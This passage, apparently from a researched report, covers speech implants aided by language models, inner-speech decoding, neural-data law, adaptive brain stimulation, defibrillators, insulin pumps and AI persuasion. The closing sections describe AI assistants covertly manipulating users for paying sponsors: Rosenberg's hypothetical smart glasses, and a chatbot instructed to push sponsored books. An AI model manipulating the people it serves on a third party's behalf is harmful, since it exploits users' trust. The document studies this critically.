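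*Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* measured how much a language model contributes to decoding Mandarin. Direct decoding got 61.5% of characters right. Adding a simple language model raised this to 73.1%, while speed fell from about 57 to 50 characters per minute. The test was small, and the confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlap.

At the other extreme, Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, decoded recordings from a person with ALS without an external language model and got 23.8% of characters wrong. Willett and colleagues also reported 23.8%, but the match is a coincidence because they counted wrong words. Most of Khanday's errors came from misplaced breaks between words, which a language model is well suited to fix.

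In competitions, language models now produce the final text. Entrants decode the same recordings, so small gains matter. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (2024) describes an entry with a word error rate of about 8.1% after two language models had processed the output of one decoder. The team then gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the candidate sentences and phonemes from ten decoders and had it produce a single sentence. *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the error rate fell to 5.77% with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for this task. Some of that gain must come from using ten decoders instead of one. The best entries in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) used a similar final step.

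### Fluent sentences the user did not mean

If a speech implant decodes "I need my bills" as "I need by bills", a listener will probably work out what the user meant. If it produces "I need my pills", the listener has no reason to suspect a mistake. The word error rate is 25% in both cases. A better language model tends to turn the first kind of error into either the correct sentence or the second kind of error. The word error rate falls when errors are corrected, but it doesn't measure whether the remaining errors have become harder to spot.

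When Harrell uses the implant at home, there is also no original sentence to compare the output with. One output was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". It is good English, and only Harrell could say that it was wrong. He rated it mostly correct. Card and colleagues relied on his ratings and had no independent way to check them. He told them he pressed the wrong rating button for less than 1% of sentences.

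Those ratings also affect later output, because the team trained new decoders on the home sentences that Harrell had confirmed as correct. If a user approved a sentence that was close enough but not what they had tried to say, the decoder would learn to associate their brain activity with the model's wording. Card and colleagues do not report that this happened, and they asked Harrell to rate strictly, even on whether a noun was plural.

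The word error rate also ignores words outside the system's vocabulary that a user wants to say. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) gives the example of a user who might want any of 1,000 equally likely words. System A supports 50 of them and never makes a mistake, while System B supports all 1,000 and is right half the time. A is more accurate on the words it supports, but it conveys the intended word only 5% of the time, against 50% for B. The paper proposes multiplying the information a system conveys about supported words, in bits, by the probability that the user's word is supported. On this measure, A scores 0.28 bits per word and B scores 3.98.

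This corrects for a small vocabulary but not for errors that still read fluently, because it treats "pills" for "bills" like any other confusion. Researchers could detect those errors only by asking users whether each sentence was what they meant. Nagarajan recommends collecting these authorship ratings and recording how often users correct or override the output.

### Chatbots that draft replies

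A decoder starts from words the user has tried to say, but some users also have a chatbot that proposes words. Scientific American describes a Neuralink volunteer who cannot speak and uses the implant with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok suggests and drafts replies, which helps him converse at a typical speed. In a later demonstration, reported by РБК-Україна, a user could imagine saying "Hey Neuralink" and then give Grok a command to carry out on a connected computer.

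Nita Farahany, the Duke ethicist who wants developers to owe users a fiduciary duty, expects a chatbot to have an outsized influence on a person's speech if it mediates everything they say. She argues that people absorb what they express into their identity, so the chatbot's design and biases could change how they think. The article does not include the volunteer's own view of the drafts. Farahany's prediction would be more convincing with evidence that users' unassisted messages drift towards the chatbot's style or opinions.

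The case for letting users choose speed is strong. Before the implant, Harrell typed about six words per minute with a head-controlled mouse, so a 40-word reply took more than six minutes, and by then the conversation had usually moved on. At the implant's 56 words per minute, the same reply takes about 43 seconds. An approximate reply that arrives on time may express more of what a person wanted to say than an exact one that comes too late. The implant is still slower than ordinary speech, but Harrell described it to Science News as transformative because he can answer his daughter and connect with his wife.

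His behaviour also suggests that perfect wording is not always his priority. He switched from speaking with sound to mouthing silently because it took less effort. He became faster, although tests showed silent speech was less accurate. At home he left about a third of his sentences imperfect and corrected only about an eighth. He may have repeated or clarified some of the imperfect ones aloud, so this is only indirect evidence of what he prefers.

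People who can speak also send messages that someone else drafted, and we normally treat a message as theirs if they read and approved it. The same standard seems right for implant users, provided they could realistically have said something else. If rejecting a draft means several minutes of work, approval is weaker evidence that the draft says what the user wanted. A user might accept a drafted joke to a friend but want to choose every word of a message to a doctor.

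### Can an implant decode inner speech?

Trying to speak is tiring for many people with paralysis, so researchers want to decode imagined speech instead. This could also expose thoughts that users meant to keep private. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied both possibilities in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, working with four people who already had electrodes in the motor cortex. Three had ALS, including Harrell, and one had had a stroke. One of the four could communicate only with his eyes.

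Imagined words produced patterns similar to those of attempted words, but weaker. Three participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder interpreted them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words, two participants had error rates between 26% and 54%. The participants nevertheless preferred inner speech because it took less physical effort and was less conspicuous.

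The decoders picked up some inner speech that people did not intend to output. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance. In another test, participants counted coloured shapes on a screen without being told to count in words. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial, as they would if people were counting silently. With the language model normally used for conversation, the decoder produced an average of two number words per counting trial for one participant and 0.45 for Harrell. It produced almost no number words when they imagined ordinary sentences.

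More open-ended thought was much harder to decode. When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about a favourite film quote, for example, the output was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The study shows that fragments of verbal thought can leak during tasks that encourage it, but not that an implant can transcribe someone's private monologue.

The leaked words might not even be the user's own. In a seven-word test, the decoder correctly identified 92% of the words the participant with the stroke heard and 80% of the words she tried to say aloud. Matt Angle of Paradromics likewise says in Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant Turned Her Thoughts Into* that his company can see words in its participant's brain activity when she "just listens". A decoder would have to distinguish listening from speaking to avoid repeating what a visitor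 has just said.

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. The first is for implants that decode attempted speech. Besides a pattern for each word, the brain recordings contained a signal that showed whether the person was trying to speak or only imagining it. The researchers trained a decoder on both kinds of speech and labelled all the imagined sentences as silence. The decoder then largely ignored inner speech and decoded attempted speech as accurately as before. They tested this only on recordings, not in live use.

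The second safeguard is for implants that decode inner speech on purpose. The system stays locked until the user imagines a keyword. In live tests with one woman, it correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75% of the time (95% confidence interval: 93.2% to nearly 100%), which corresponds to one mistake in 80 trials. In everyday use, the system would have to monitor for the keyword all day, so even a low rate of false alarms could unlock it regularly. Once the system is unlocked, the keyword cannot separate a sentence the user wants to say from a passing thought.

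Neuralink's demonstration made such safeguards more urgent. Users previously had to switch the recording of speech signals on and off manually. According to РБК-Україна, the system now detects when a user wants to speak and starts decoding by itself. This saves effort but removes a simple barrier between thinking and speaking.

### What neural-data laws protect

An imagined password controls what comes out of the implant, but the system still has to record and analyse inner speech to recognise the password. Harrell's system has a privacy mode that saves nothing while he talks as usual. Without such a mode, users depend on rules about what others may do with the recordings. According to Scientific American, medical regulation and privacy protections cover clinical implants, but consumer headsets that record brain activity from the scalp have little legal oversight. In 2024 the Neurorights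 Foundation, a non-profit, examined the policies of 30 consumer companies and found that nearly all had complete control over users' data.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court applied this protection and ordered Emotiv, an American headset maker, to delete a former senator's brain data.

Colorado and California passed the first American state laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado added neural data to the sensitive data that companies need consent to process, but only if they use it, or intend to use it, to identify someone. The law might not cover a company that only wants to know a customer's mood. California's law, which took effect in January 2025, has no such condition. It covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system and lets consumers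 limit how companies use them.

Inferences are less well protected. California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a guess about someone's mood from their typing. Its general privacy law does treat inferences that a company uses to build a consumer profile as personal information, which gives people some rights over them. Farahany and Marcello Ienca, a neuroethicist at the Technical University of Munich, consider such laws insufficient. They fear that companies could combine neural recordings with other data, infer a person's mental health or political allegiance, and sell the result. The distinction between recordings and inferences is especially awkward for speech implants, because a decoded sentence is itself inferred from a recording and usually reveals far more than the recorded voltages.

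UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not binding, so protection from such inferences depends on the laws each country passes. In the United States, three senators introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require the Federal Trade Commission to review how the law should protect neurotechnology data. The bill would not itself give users new rights over their data.

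All these measures cover data after a device has collected it. Farahany told Scientific American that she now worries more about what happens on the device itself. A company could store every recording securely and sell none of them, but still supply a language model that changes "bills" to "pills".

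## What happens when an implant regulates the body on its own?

An implant that steadies movement or restarts a heart acts on its own measurements of the body. Unlike a speech implant, which shows its user a sentence that the user can reject, it gives the user nothing to read, and the user often finds out about a mistake by feeling its effects. Clinicians therefore set limits beforehand on what the device may do.

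Adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease shows in detail how an implant can regulate the body on its own, and researchers are starting to add machine learning to it. Defibrillators and insulin pumps mostly follow fixed rules or formulas and are not AI in any useful sense. They are worth studying here because people have lived with them longer, so conflicts between what a device is set to do and what its user wants have had more time to appear.

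### From a brain signal to a change in current

Parkinson's disease slows movement, stiffens muscles and often causes tremor. The drug levodopa relieves these symptoms for a few hours, so many patients alternate between "on" periods, when they move well, and "off" periods, when they don't. Treatment can also cause involuntary movements called dyskinesias. Conventional deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends a constant current, usually into the subthalamic nucleus, a region that helps control movement. The current doesn't change as the drug takes effect or wears off.

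Adaptive DBS is meant to follow these swings. The implanted electrodes also record the combined electrical activity of nearby neurons. In many patients, the part of this signal that oscillates 13 to 30 times a second, called the beta band, is strong when the patient is slow and stiff. It weakens when the drug or the current relieves these symptoms. The implant measures the beta band and raises the current when it is strong.

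An early version of adaptive deep brain stimulation used a single threshold that researchers chose by judgement. When the beta signal crossed it, the stimulator ramped up to a preset voltage over a quarter of a second (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2014, *Controlling Parkinson's Disease With Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*). Medtronic's Percept implants now offer a single-threshold mode and a slower mode with two thresholds. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) gives typical settings for both.

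Suppose a patient's beta signal varies between 1 and 3 microvolts over the day, and the clinician allows a current of 2 to 3 milliamps.

- In single-threshold mode, the threshold would be halfway up the range, at 2 microvolts. Above it, the current rises towards 3 milliamps within a fraction of a second, and below it the current falls back towards 2. This is fast enough to cut short a burst of beta activity that lasts more than half a second.
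- In dual-threshold mode, the upper threshold would be 20% of the range below the peak, at 2.6 microvolts, and the lower one 20% above the bottom, at 1.4. The current rises while the signal is above 2.6, falls while it is below 1.4, and otherwise stays where it is. The implant updates it every few minutes, so it follows the drug wearing off and ignores single bursts.

Neither mode involves machine learning. Both are fixed rules with numbers that a clinician has chosen for one patient.

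### Who sets the limits, and what the signal misses

The clinician finds the lowest current that controls the symptoms and the highest that causes no side effects, and the implant keeps the current between the two. The clinician also chooses the electrode contacts and sets the thresholds, and has to revisit these choices because the beta signal changes with medication and as the disease progresses.

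Patients have much less to adjust. They usually carry a handset that can turn stimulation off, and a clinician can let them switch between stored programs, such as an adaptive one and a continuous one. They don't normally set the thresholds, but they influence the loop indirectly when they take levodopa, which lowers the beta signal and therefore the current.

The beta signal is a proxy for how well the patient can move. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, it accounts for only about 17% to 20% of the variation in symptom severity between patients. This is less of a problem for the implant, which compares a patient with the same patient an hour earlier. A more serious limitation is that beta activity does not track tremor, so the signal could be low while a patient is shaking, and the implant would reduce the current. Even so, patients with tremor did no worse than others in recent trials,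 so the choice of signal may matter less than it should in theory.

The signal that the implant records can also be inaccurate. The heartbeat and ordinary movements produce electrical activity in the beta band, and the software has only basic ways to filter it out. If walking makes the recorded signal stronger, the implant may increase the current even though the patient's symptoms are no worse. The maximum current set by the clinician limits the harm from such an error but does not help the implant detect it.

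### From four patients to ADAPT-PD

Most early studies lasted hours or took place in a hospital. Oehrn and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, tested the idea in daily life with four men. Each received adaptive and continuous stimulation in random order, without knowing which was on. The researchers used machine learning to search each man's recordings for the signal that best followed his symptoms. The best signal was a rhythm faster than beta, at about 65 cycles a second, half the stimulation frequency. This rhythm was strong when the medication was working, so the device reduced the current when the signal was strong, the opposite of the rule used with beta. According to *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, the men spent about half as much time with their most bothersome symptom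 during adaptive stimulation. Their quality of life also improved.

The blinding makes this good evidence that adaptive stimulation can help, but results from four men selected for a research implant are weak evidence about patients in general. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial, ADAPT-PD, which had more participants but weaker blinding. It enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already stable on continuous DBS. Participants spent a month on their existing settings, and clinicians then took up to two months to set up two adaptive modes. Patients who tolerated both modes spent 30 days in each, in random order, without knowing which one they were using. They did know when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation.

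Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview* reports that 57 of the 68 people enrolled had a usable signal. Forty-five reached the evaluation, 30 of them in both modes, so about a third of the 68 dropped out before anyone measured the benefit.

The main outcome was the number of hours a day that patients were "on" without troublesome dyskinesias, according to diaries they filled in every half hour.

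| | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 40 | 35 |
| Met the trial's criterion | 91% | 79% |
| Average change in good "on" time | +1.3 hours a day | +0.6 hours a day |
| Patients who did better / worse | 22 / 13 | 13 / 16 |
| Patients with stimulation-related side effects | 12.5% | 22.9% |

The percentages in the second row can show that adaptive stimulation is tolerable, but not that it is better than continuous stimulation. A patient met the criterion by losing no more than two hours of good time a day, a threshold that the researchers adopted after the fact. Patients in the dual-threshold group averaged 12.3 good hours a day on continuous stimulation, and a patient who dropped from that average to 10.5 would have counted as a success.

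The average gains are more encouraging, though Koeglsperger and colleagues put them near the smallest change that patients would find meaningful. Starting DBS often adds three to five hours. Koeglsperger and colleagues also point out that reprogramming continuous DBS can bring gains similar in size to those in the trial. Some of the improvement may have come from the weeks of extra attention patients received from their clinicians and from knowing that they were trying something new. Medtronic itself states that it cannot conclude that adaptive stimulation is superior. In single-threshold mode, more patients got worse than better, so a few large gains probably raised the average.

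Side effects were common while clinicians were finding the right settings. About 23% of patients had worse Parkinson's symptoms and about 25% had dyskinesias. Reprogramming resolved every stimulation-related problem except one case of insomnia. The device caused no serious adverse events through about ten months of further use.

### Why patients chose a mode that gave them fewer good hours

Forty-four of the 45 people who finished the evaluation stayed on adaptive stimulation, which Medtronic presents as a 98% preference for it. That figure excludes everyone who had dropped out by then. The 44 who stayed on it were 65% of the 68 people who enrolled.

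The diaries did not predict these choices well. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though they had less good "on" time with it. The researchers suggest that these patients may have valued steadier days, fewer side effects at particular hours or more confidence. The patients' reasons support this in part, since 66% cited fewer fluctuations in their symptoms. But patients also knew which treatment was new, and overall quality-of-life scores did not change. Diary hours may be a poor proxy for what patients want, or patients' hopes may have influenced their preferences, and a trial without blinding can't distinguish between these explanations.

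This problem is less likely to affect preferences between the two adaptive modes, because patients did not know which mode they were using. Eleven preferred dual threshold, ten preferred single threshold and six had no preference. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 17 of 27 preferred dual threshold, but they seem to have counted the six patients with no preference.

The energy an implant delivers is a clearer example of a misleading measure, because reducing it doesn't always make the battery last longer. Researchers had hoped that stimulating only when necessary would save power, and a review of 19 small studies found that it cut the energy delivered by about 55%. In ADAPT-PD the reduction was only about 11% to 15%, depending on the mode and the report. Measuring the brain signal also uses power. Medtronic found that in single-threshold mode the implant delivered 15% less energy, but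 its median battery life worsened by 4% a year. Battery life matters more to patients than energy delivered, because replacing an exhausted implant usually means another operation.

### Adding machine learning

Results since ADAPT-PD come from small groups. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight people in Berlin who switched to the commercial system. Their well-being improved and six stayed on it, but they knew which treatment they were receiving. Signal artefacts also sometimes made the implant adjust stimulation wrongly.

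Other researchers are trying to help with walking, which changes too fast for a rule that updates every few minutes. Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease*, searched five patients' recordings for a signal that marks when the opposite leg swings forward. They then loaded a simple statistical classifier into the implant, which varied the current within each step between half and all of the patient's usual amplitude. Three patients tried adaptive and continuous stimulation at home for eight to ten days per setting, and neither they nor the researchers knew which setting was active. They fell less often on adaptive stimulation and had no adverse events. The classifier made occasional errors, and three people are too few to show how often it would cause or prevent a fall.

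In *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease*, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to tell from the brain signal whether a person was sitting, standing or walking, and used the decoders' output to choose the stimulation. They report that walking improved without a loss of control over other symptoms. But in another study of walking, summarised in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, stimulation that responded to the length of beta bursts did only as well as continuous stimulation.

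In the work by Oehrn and by Louie, machine learning helped to choose or classify the signal, and researchers set the controller before patients took it home. Setting the controller in advance gives some protection against neuroadaptive overfitting, the drift towards a short-term measure. A fixed rule can still have the wrong target, but the error is easier to find because it is consistent. For implants that keep adapting, Nagarajan recommends cautious updates, a safe default when the software's estimates are uncertain, and review by a clinician.

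### A defibrillator that shocks a dying patient

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm. If the heart beats dangerously fast for long enough, the device tries to restore a normal rhythm, with a painful shock if necessary. It follows programmed rules about rate and rhythm and does not learn.

An implanted defibrillator uses shocks to stop dangerous heart rhythms, and a dying heart often develops those rhythms. Goldstein and colleagues (2004), in *Management of Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators in End-of-Life Care*, interviewed the next of kin of 100 patients who had died with a defibrillator. Clinicians had discussed switching off the shocks with only 27 of the patients, and eight patients received a shock in the minutes before death. In a 2010 survey by Goldstein and colleagues, 58% of 414 American hospices reported that a patient had been shocked in the past year,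 and only 10% had a policy on deactivation. Relatives' memories may be unreliable, but the devices also record shocks. Kinch Westerdahl and colleagues (2014), in *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Therapy Before Death*, examined 125 defibrillators removed after death and found that 31% of the patients had received shocks in their last 24 hours. These figures are more than a decade old, and practice may have improved.

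The patient wanted the device's help when it was implanted, and it keeps working as the patient wanted then, even after the patient has come to want a peaceful death. A more accurate detector would not solve this, because the device has detected the rhythm correctly but cannot detect that the patient's wishes have changed.

A clinician can switch off a defibrillator's shocks with an external programmer, without surgery, and leave any pacemaker function running. In an emergency, a magnet taped over the chest suspends shocks in most models. Patients generally can't turn off the shocks themselves, so they depend on someone raising the subject. Under the 2017 American guideline on ventricular arrhythmias, clinicians should explain when they implant or replace a defibrillator that its shocks can be turned off whenever the patient chooses, and discuss it again near the end of life. A 2010 consensus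 statement from the Heart Rhythm Society treats deactivation as part of a patient's right to refuse treatment and distinguishes it from assisted suicide. It also calls for clinicians who object personally to find a colleague who will do it.

### Entering carbohydrates that nobody ate

Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and an algorithm that adjusts the insulin every few minutes. Most systems still need the user to enter the carbohydrates in each meal, because insulin from a pump acts more slowly than food raises blood glucose.

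Some users overrule an insulin pump's algorithm by entering a snack they haven't eaten, so that the pump delivers insulin for it. They call these entries "fake carbs" or "phantom carbs". This works because the pump handles meals and high glucose readings differently. When it corrects a high reading, it aims for a target within limits set by the maker and subtracts insulin still active from earlier doses. Many calculators don't subtract that insulin from a meal dose, and the pump can't check whether the user ate.

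Suppose a user's glucose is 200 mg/dL and she wants to lower it to 100. Her pump gives one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers her glucose by about 50 mg/dL. She enters 20 grams that she doesn't eat, receives two units and expects to reach 100. If the algorithm has already given one extra unit that has yet to take effect, her glucose is heading for 50, well below the 70 mg/dL threshold for hypoglycaemia. The algorithm will reduce its background insulin as her glucose falls, which limits the drop, but the insulin already delivered can't be removed. Severe hypoglycaemia can cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness.

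The false entry also stays in her records. A clinician who sees large snacks without the expected rise in glucose may conclude that her meal doses are too strong. Most of these algorithms use control-engineering formulas that predict glucose or react to its changes, and many would not count as machine learning. Some adjust their settings to recent insulin use, and those could dose more aggressively after weeks of false meal entries.

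It is hard to tell how often people enter snacks they haven't eaten, because the pump records false entries the same way as real ones, and surveys depend on people admitting to something their clinicians have probably advised against.

The algorithm doses cautiously because its maker and regulator want to avoid hypoglycaemia. Users usually want that too, but they disagree with the maker and regulator about how much risk is worth taking for a lower glucose reading. Sometimes the user has better information, for instance if she knows that an infection is making her insulin less effective. The best response is to give users an honest way to request more insulin. In its automatic mode, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G aimed at 120 mg/dL and did not let users choose a lower everyday target. Its successor, the 780G, allows targets down to 100. The app CamAPS FX has a "Boost" setting for when someone needs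 more insulin than usual. Such controls let users indicate what they want without giving the algorithm false data by entering a meal they haven't eaten.

### A patient who wanted to be happier

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a man who had deep brain stimulation (DBS) for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. The electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. When a clinician tested different voltages, the man's mood rose with the voltage, up to a level he found overwhelming. He later asked for a setting that would make him happier than the clinician thought the treatment required.

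This was ordinary DBS, with no feedback loop and no machine learning. The clinician set the current to treat the illness, and the stimulator delivered it. The patient could ask for a change or refuse treatment, but he could not set the higher level himself.

There is a good case for granting the request. The man could explain what he wanted, and no one knew better than he did how he felt. Doctors treat low mood without requiring that patients end up no happier than average, so it is hard to justify a rule that lets stimulation relieve misery but not add happiness. If the higher setting caused no harm, refusing it would impose the clinician's idea of a normal mood on him.

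The strongest reason for refusing is that the current may affect the patient's judgement in making the request. Stimulating the reward system can cause hypomania, a state of raised mood and energy in which people may spend recklessly or take risks while feeling well. Other people might therefore notice the harm before the patient does. Little was also known about the effects of years at such a setting. Patients have a right to refuse treatment, but that right does not oblige a doctor to provide whatever they request.

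These objections support caution more than a flat refusal. The clinician could ask the man to decide while he was on the lower setting. If he still wanted more, they could try a small increase for a fixed period, agree beforehand on what would end the trial, and ask someone close to him to watch for changes in his behaviour. If he then functioned well and still preferred the higher setting, his preference should count most.

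Researchers are developing closed-loop stimulation for depression and other psychiatric conditions. Such an implant would need a target, so someone would have to decide which mood counts as good enough. The question on which this man and his clinician disagreed would then be settled by a threshold in the device, and the patient might not know that anyone had chosen it.

### What people with brain implants report

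Critics of closed-loop brain implants often worry that patients will feel less like themselves. The few interview studies give mixed support for this worry. For *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation and Self-Perception in Clinical Treatment of Refractory Epilepsy*, Haeusermann and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 patients and their caregivers. The patients had a responsive neurostimulator, which detects brain activity just before or at the start of a seizure and delivers a pulse to stop it. The patients generally did not think the device had changed their personality or sense of who they were. It did change how they understood their epilepsy, because they could look at its recordings with their doctors.

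People whose implant didn't stimulate the brain reacted more strongly. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that used recorded brain activity to warn them of a likely seizure. Some felt more confident and in control, while others described distress and a break in their sense of self. Being told what one's brain is about to do may affect identity more than a pulse that passes unnoticed. This is only a possibility, because the two studies were small, with 12 and six people, and involved different devices.

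Klein and colleagues spoke to 15 people who had received DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder (*Brain-computer interface-based control of closed-loop brain stimulation*, 2016). Their main concerns included control over the device and whether their feelings would be authentically theirs. Their own implants were not closed-loop, so they were imagining an adaptive device rather than describing one. None of these studies can reliably estimate what proportion of patients feel more or less themselves, or what proportion would want to take over from the algorithm.

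Clinical trials could have collected this evidence on a larger scale but rarely did. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies of closed-loop systems, mostly for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and tremor. Only one contained a dedicated assessment of ethical issues. None evaluated effects on identity, and only 15 measured quality of life after treatment. Forty-one included reports from patients or families, mainly about seizures, side effects and how tolerable the system was. Some patients never noticed the stimulation and others could tell when it was on, which is relevant to their sense of agency.

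The count of one in 66 probably exaggerates the neglect of ethics, because many of the studies were short technical tests that would not normally discuss it at length, and at least three seem to describe the same 256 trial participants. The missing data on identity are a more serious gap, since nobody can recover them later from seizure counts. Researchers learned by asking that one patient in the review chose to leave his tremor implant off because he worried more about repeated operations to replace the battery than about his tremor.

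### How much control do patients give up?

A patient who moves from continuous to adaptive DBS loses more predictability than control. Continuous stimulation did not let the patient choose the current from minute to minute either, and both kinds stay within limits set by a clinician. But after a bad hour, a patient on adaptive stimulation has to consider the implant as a possible cause, along with the disease and the timing of a pill. In ADAPT-PD, the average benefit was modest and uncertain, as was the harm, and most of those who completed the evaluation wanted to continue. These results support offering adaptive DBS to people with a stable signal, with continuous stimulation as the fallback, but they are a weak reason to press it on anyone who is content with continuous stimulation.

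The balance is different for epilepsy because a seizure may leave the patient unable to act, so the implant must respond on its own. The benefits can be large, but four papers in the review by Haag and colleagues reported suicidal thoughts or acts among people with responsive neurostimulators, including several deaths. Most of those affected had a history of depression, and a comparison with patients whose stimulation was off found no significant difference. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the device was responsible, but it does justify monitoring patients' mood as well as their seizures.

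Consent is harder for an implant that will change its own behaviour. *From trade-offs to translation*, a 2026 roadmap for neurotechnology, argues that agreeing once, before surgery, is not enough when a system keeps adapting for years. Agreeing once also seems insufficient for a device that never changes, such as the defibrillator, because the patient changes over time.

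## Can a worn assistant steer its wearer?

A worn assistant can affect what its wearer does only through what she sees, hears or feels, whereas a brain stimulator or an insulin pump changes the body directly. Louis Rosenberg, who has worked on augmented reality since the early 1990s and is now chief scientist at Unanimous AI, thinks this indirect influence could still be a very strong form of control.

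### A thermostat for people

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), Rosenberg compares a worn assistant to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heater on and off to keep it near a target. In his comparison, the wearer takes the place of the room, and a paying sponsor sets the target, or "influence objective", such as getting the wearer to buy something in a particular shop. Sensors such as cameras and microphones replace the thermometer, and a generative AI that controls what the wearer sees and hears replaces the heater.

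The argument needs five premises:

1. The device can observe how its wearer reacts, from her gaze, voice, face and perhaps her pulse.
2. It can speak to her privately while she is making a choice.
3. Someone other than the wearer can set its objective.
4. It can change its tactics according to her reactions and repeat this until it succeeds.
5. She cannot tell when it stops helping her and starts influencing her.

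If all five hold, the wearer is in a closed loop, much like a patient with adaptive brain stimulation, except that a sponsor has chosen the target.

Rosenberg's main example is a man in a coffeehouse who wants a new car. While he looks away, his glasses add a virtual couple at the next table, and he takes them for real customers. They chat until the device detects that he is listening, then start to praise a car. If he pays more attention when they mention the engine, they talk about performance. If the sound system bores him, they stop discussing it. This would require glasses that can add convincing people to a real room, and Rosenberg distinguishes such devices from today's smart glasses, which only annotate the view. A voice in the ear needs much less technology. In an article for VentureBeat, he predicts that wearers will trust that voice more than they should because it will usually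 give them useful advice.

He also expects people to feel disadvantaged without such a device. Eadicicco reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said much the same on an earnings call.

This is an engineer's argument, and Rosenberg reports no experiment on a device that does all of these things. A hypothetical calculation shows how much the fourth premise matters. If a whispered suggestion leads to a sale 5% of the time and attempts are independent, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one sale, without any adaptation. But suppose the 5% is an average over four tactics, three of which work 2% of the time and one 14%. A device that had already identified the best tactic and used it 20 times would have a 95% chance of making at least one sale.

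Finding the best tactic is the hard part, because sales are too rare for the device to learn from them quickly. The first premise matters because a smile or a longer glance gives the device some feedback on every attempt. But a smile is only a proxy for a sale, so the device might learn to amuse its wearer instead of persuading her. Suggestions can also lose their effect with repetition, as the HeartSteps walking prompts may have done.

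### Persuasion by typed conversation

The best evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from text chats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader, without knowing whether it was an AI or a human. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21p.

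The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

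An assistant speaking through an earpiece could not deliver that many words. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 160 words a minute, a 294-word reply would last almost two minutes, and few people would listen that long while choosing a sandwich. The assistant would probably lose much of the advantage measured here. It might still match a coached debater if short spoken messages work as well as short typed ones, but these experiments did not test speech.

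They also leave Rosenberg's fourth premise largely untested. The AI could respond to what people typed, but not to their eyes or tone of voice. If the number of claims explains most of its lead, close adaptation to the listener may matter less than he supposes.

Most of the effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again after five to ten months. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about whether a single conversation can change beliefs for long, but a sponsor who wants a wearer to buy lunch needs to influence her for only a few minutes.

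### A chatbot with a hidden sponsor

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closer to Rosenberg's third and fifth premises. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to keep. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without any influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the last column of the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

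| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
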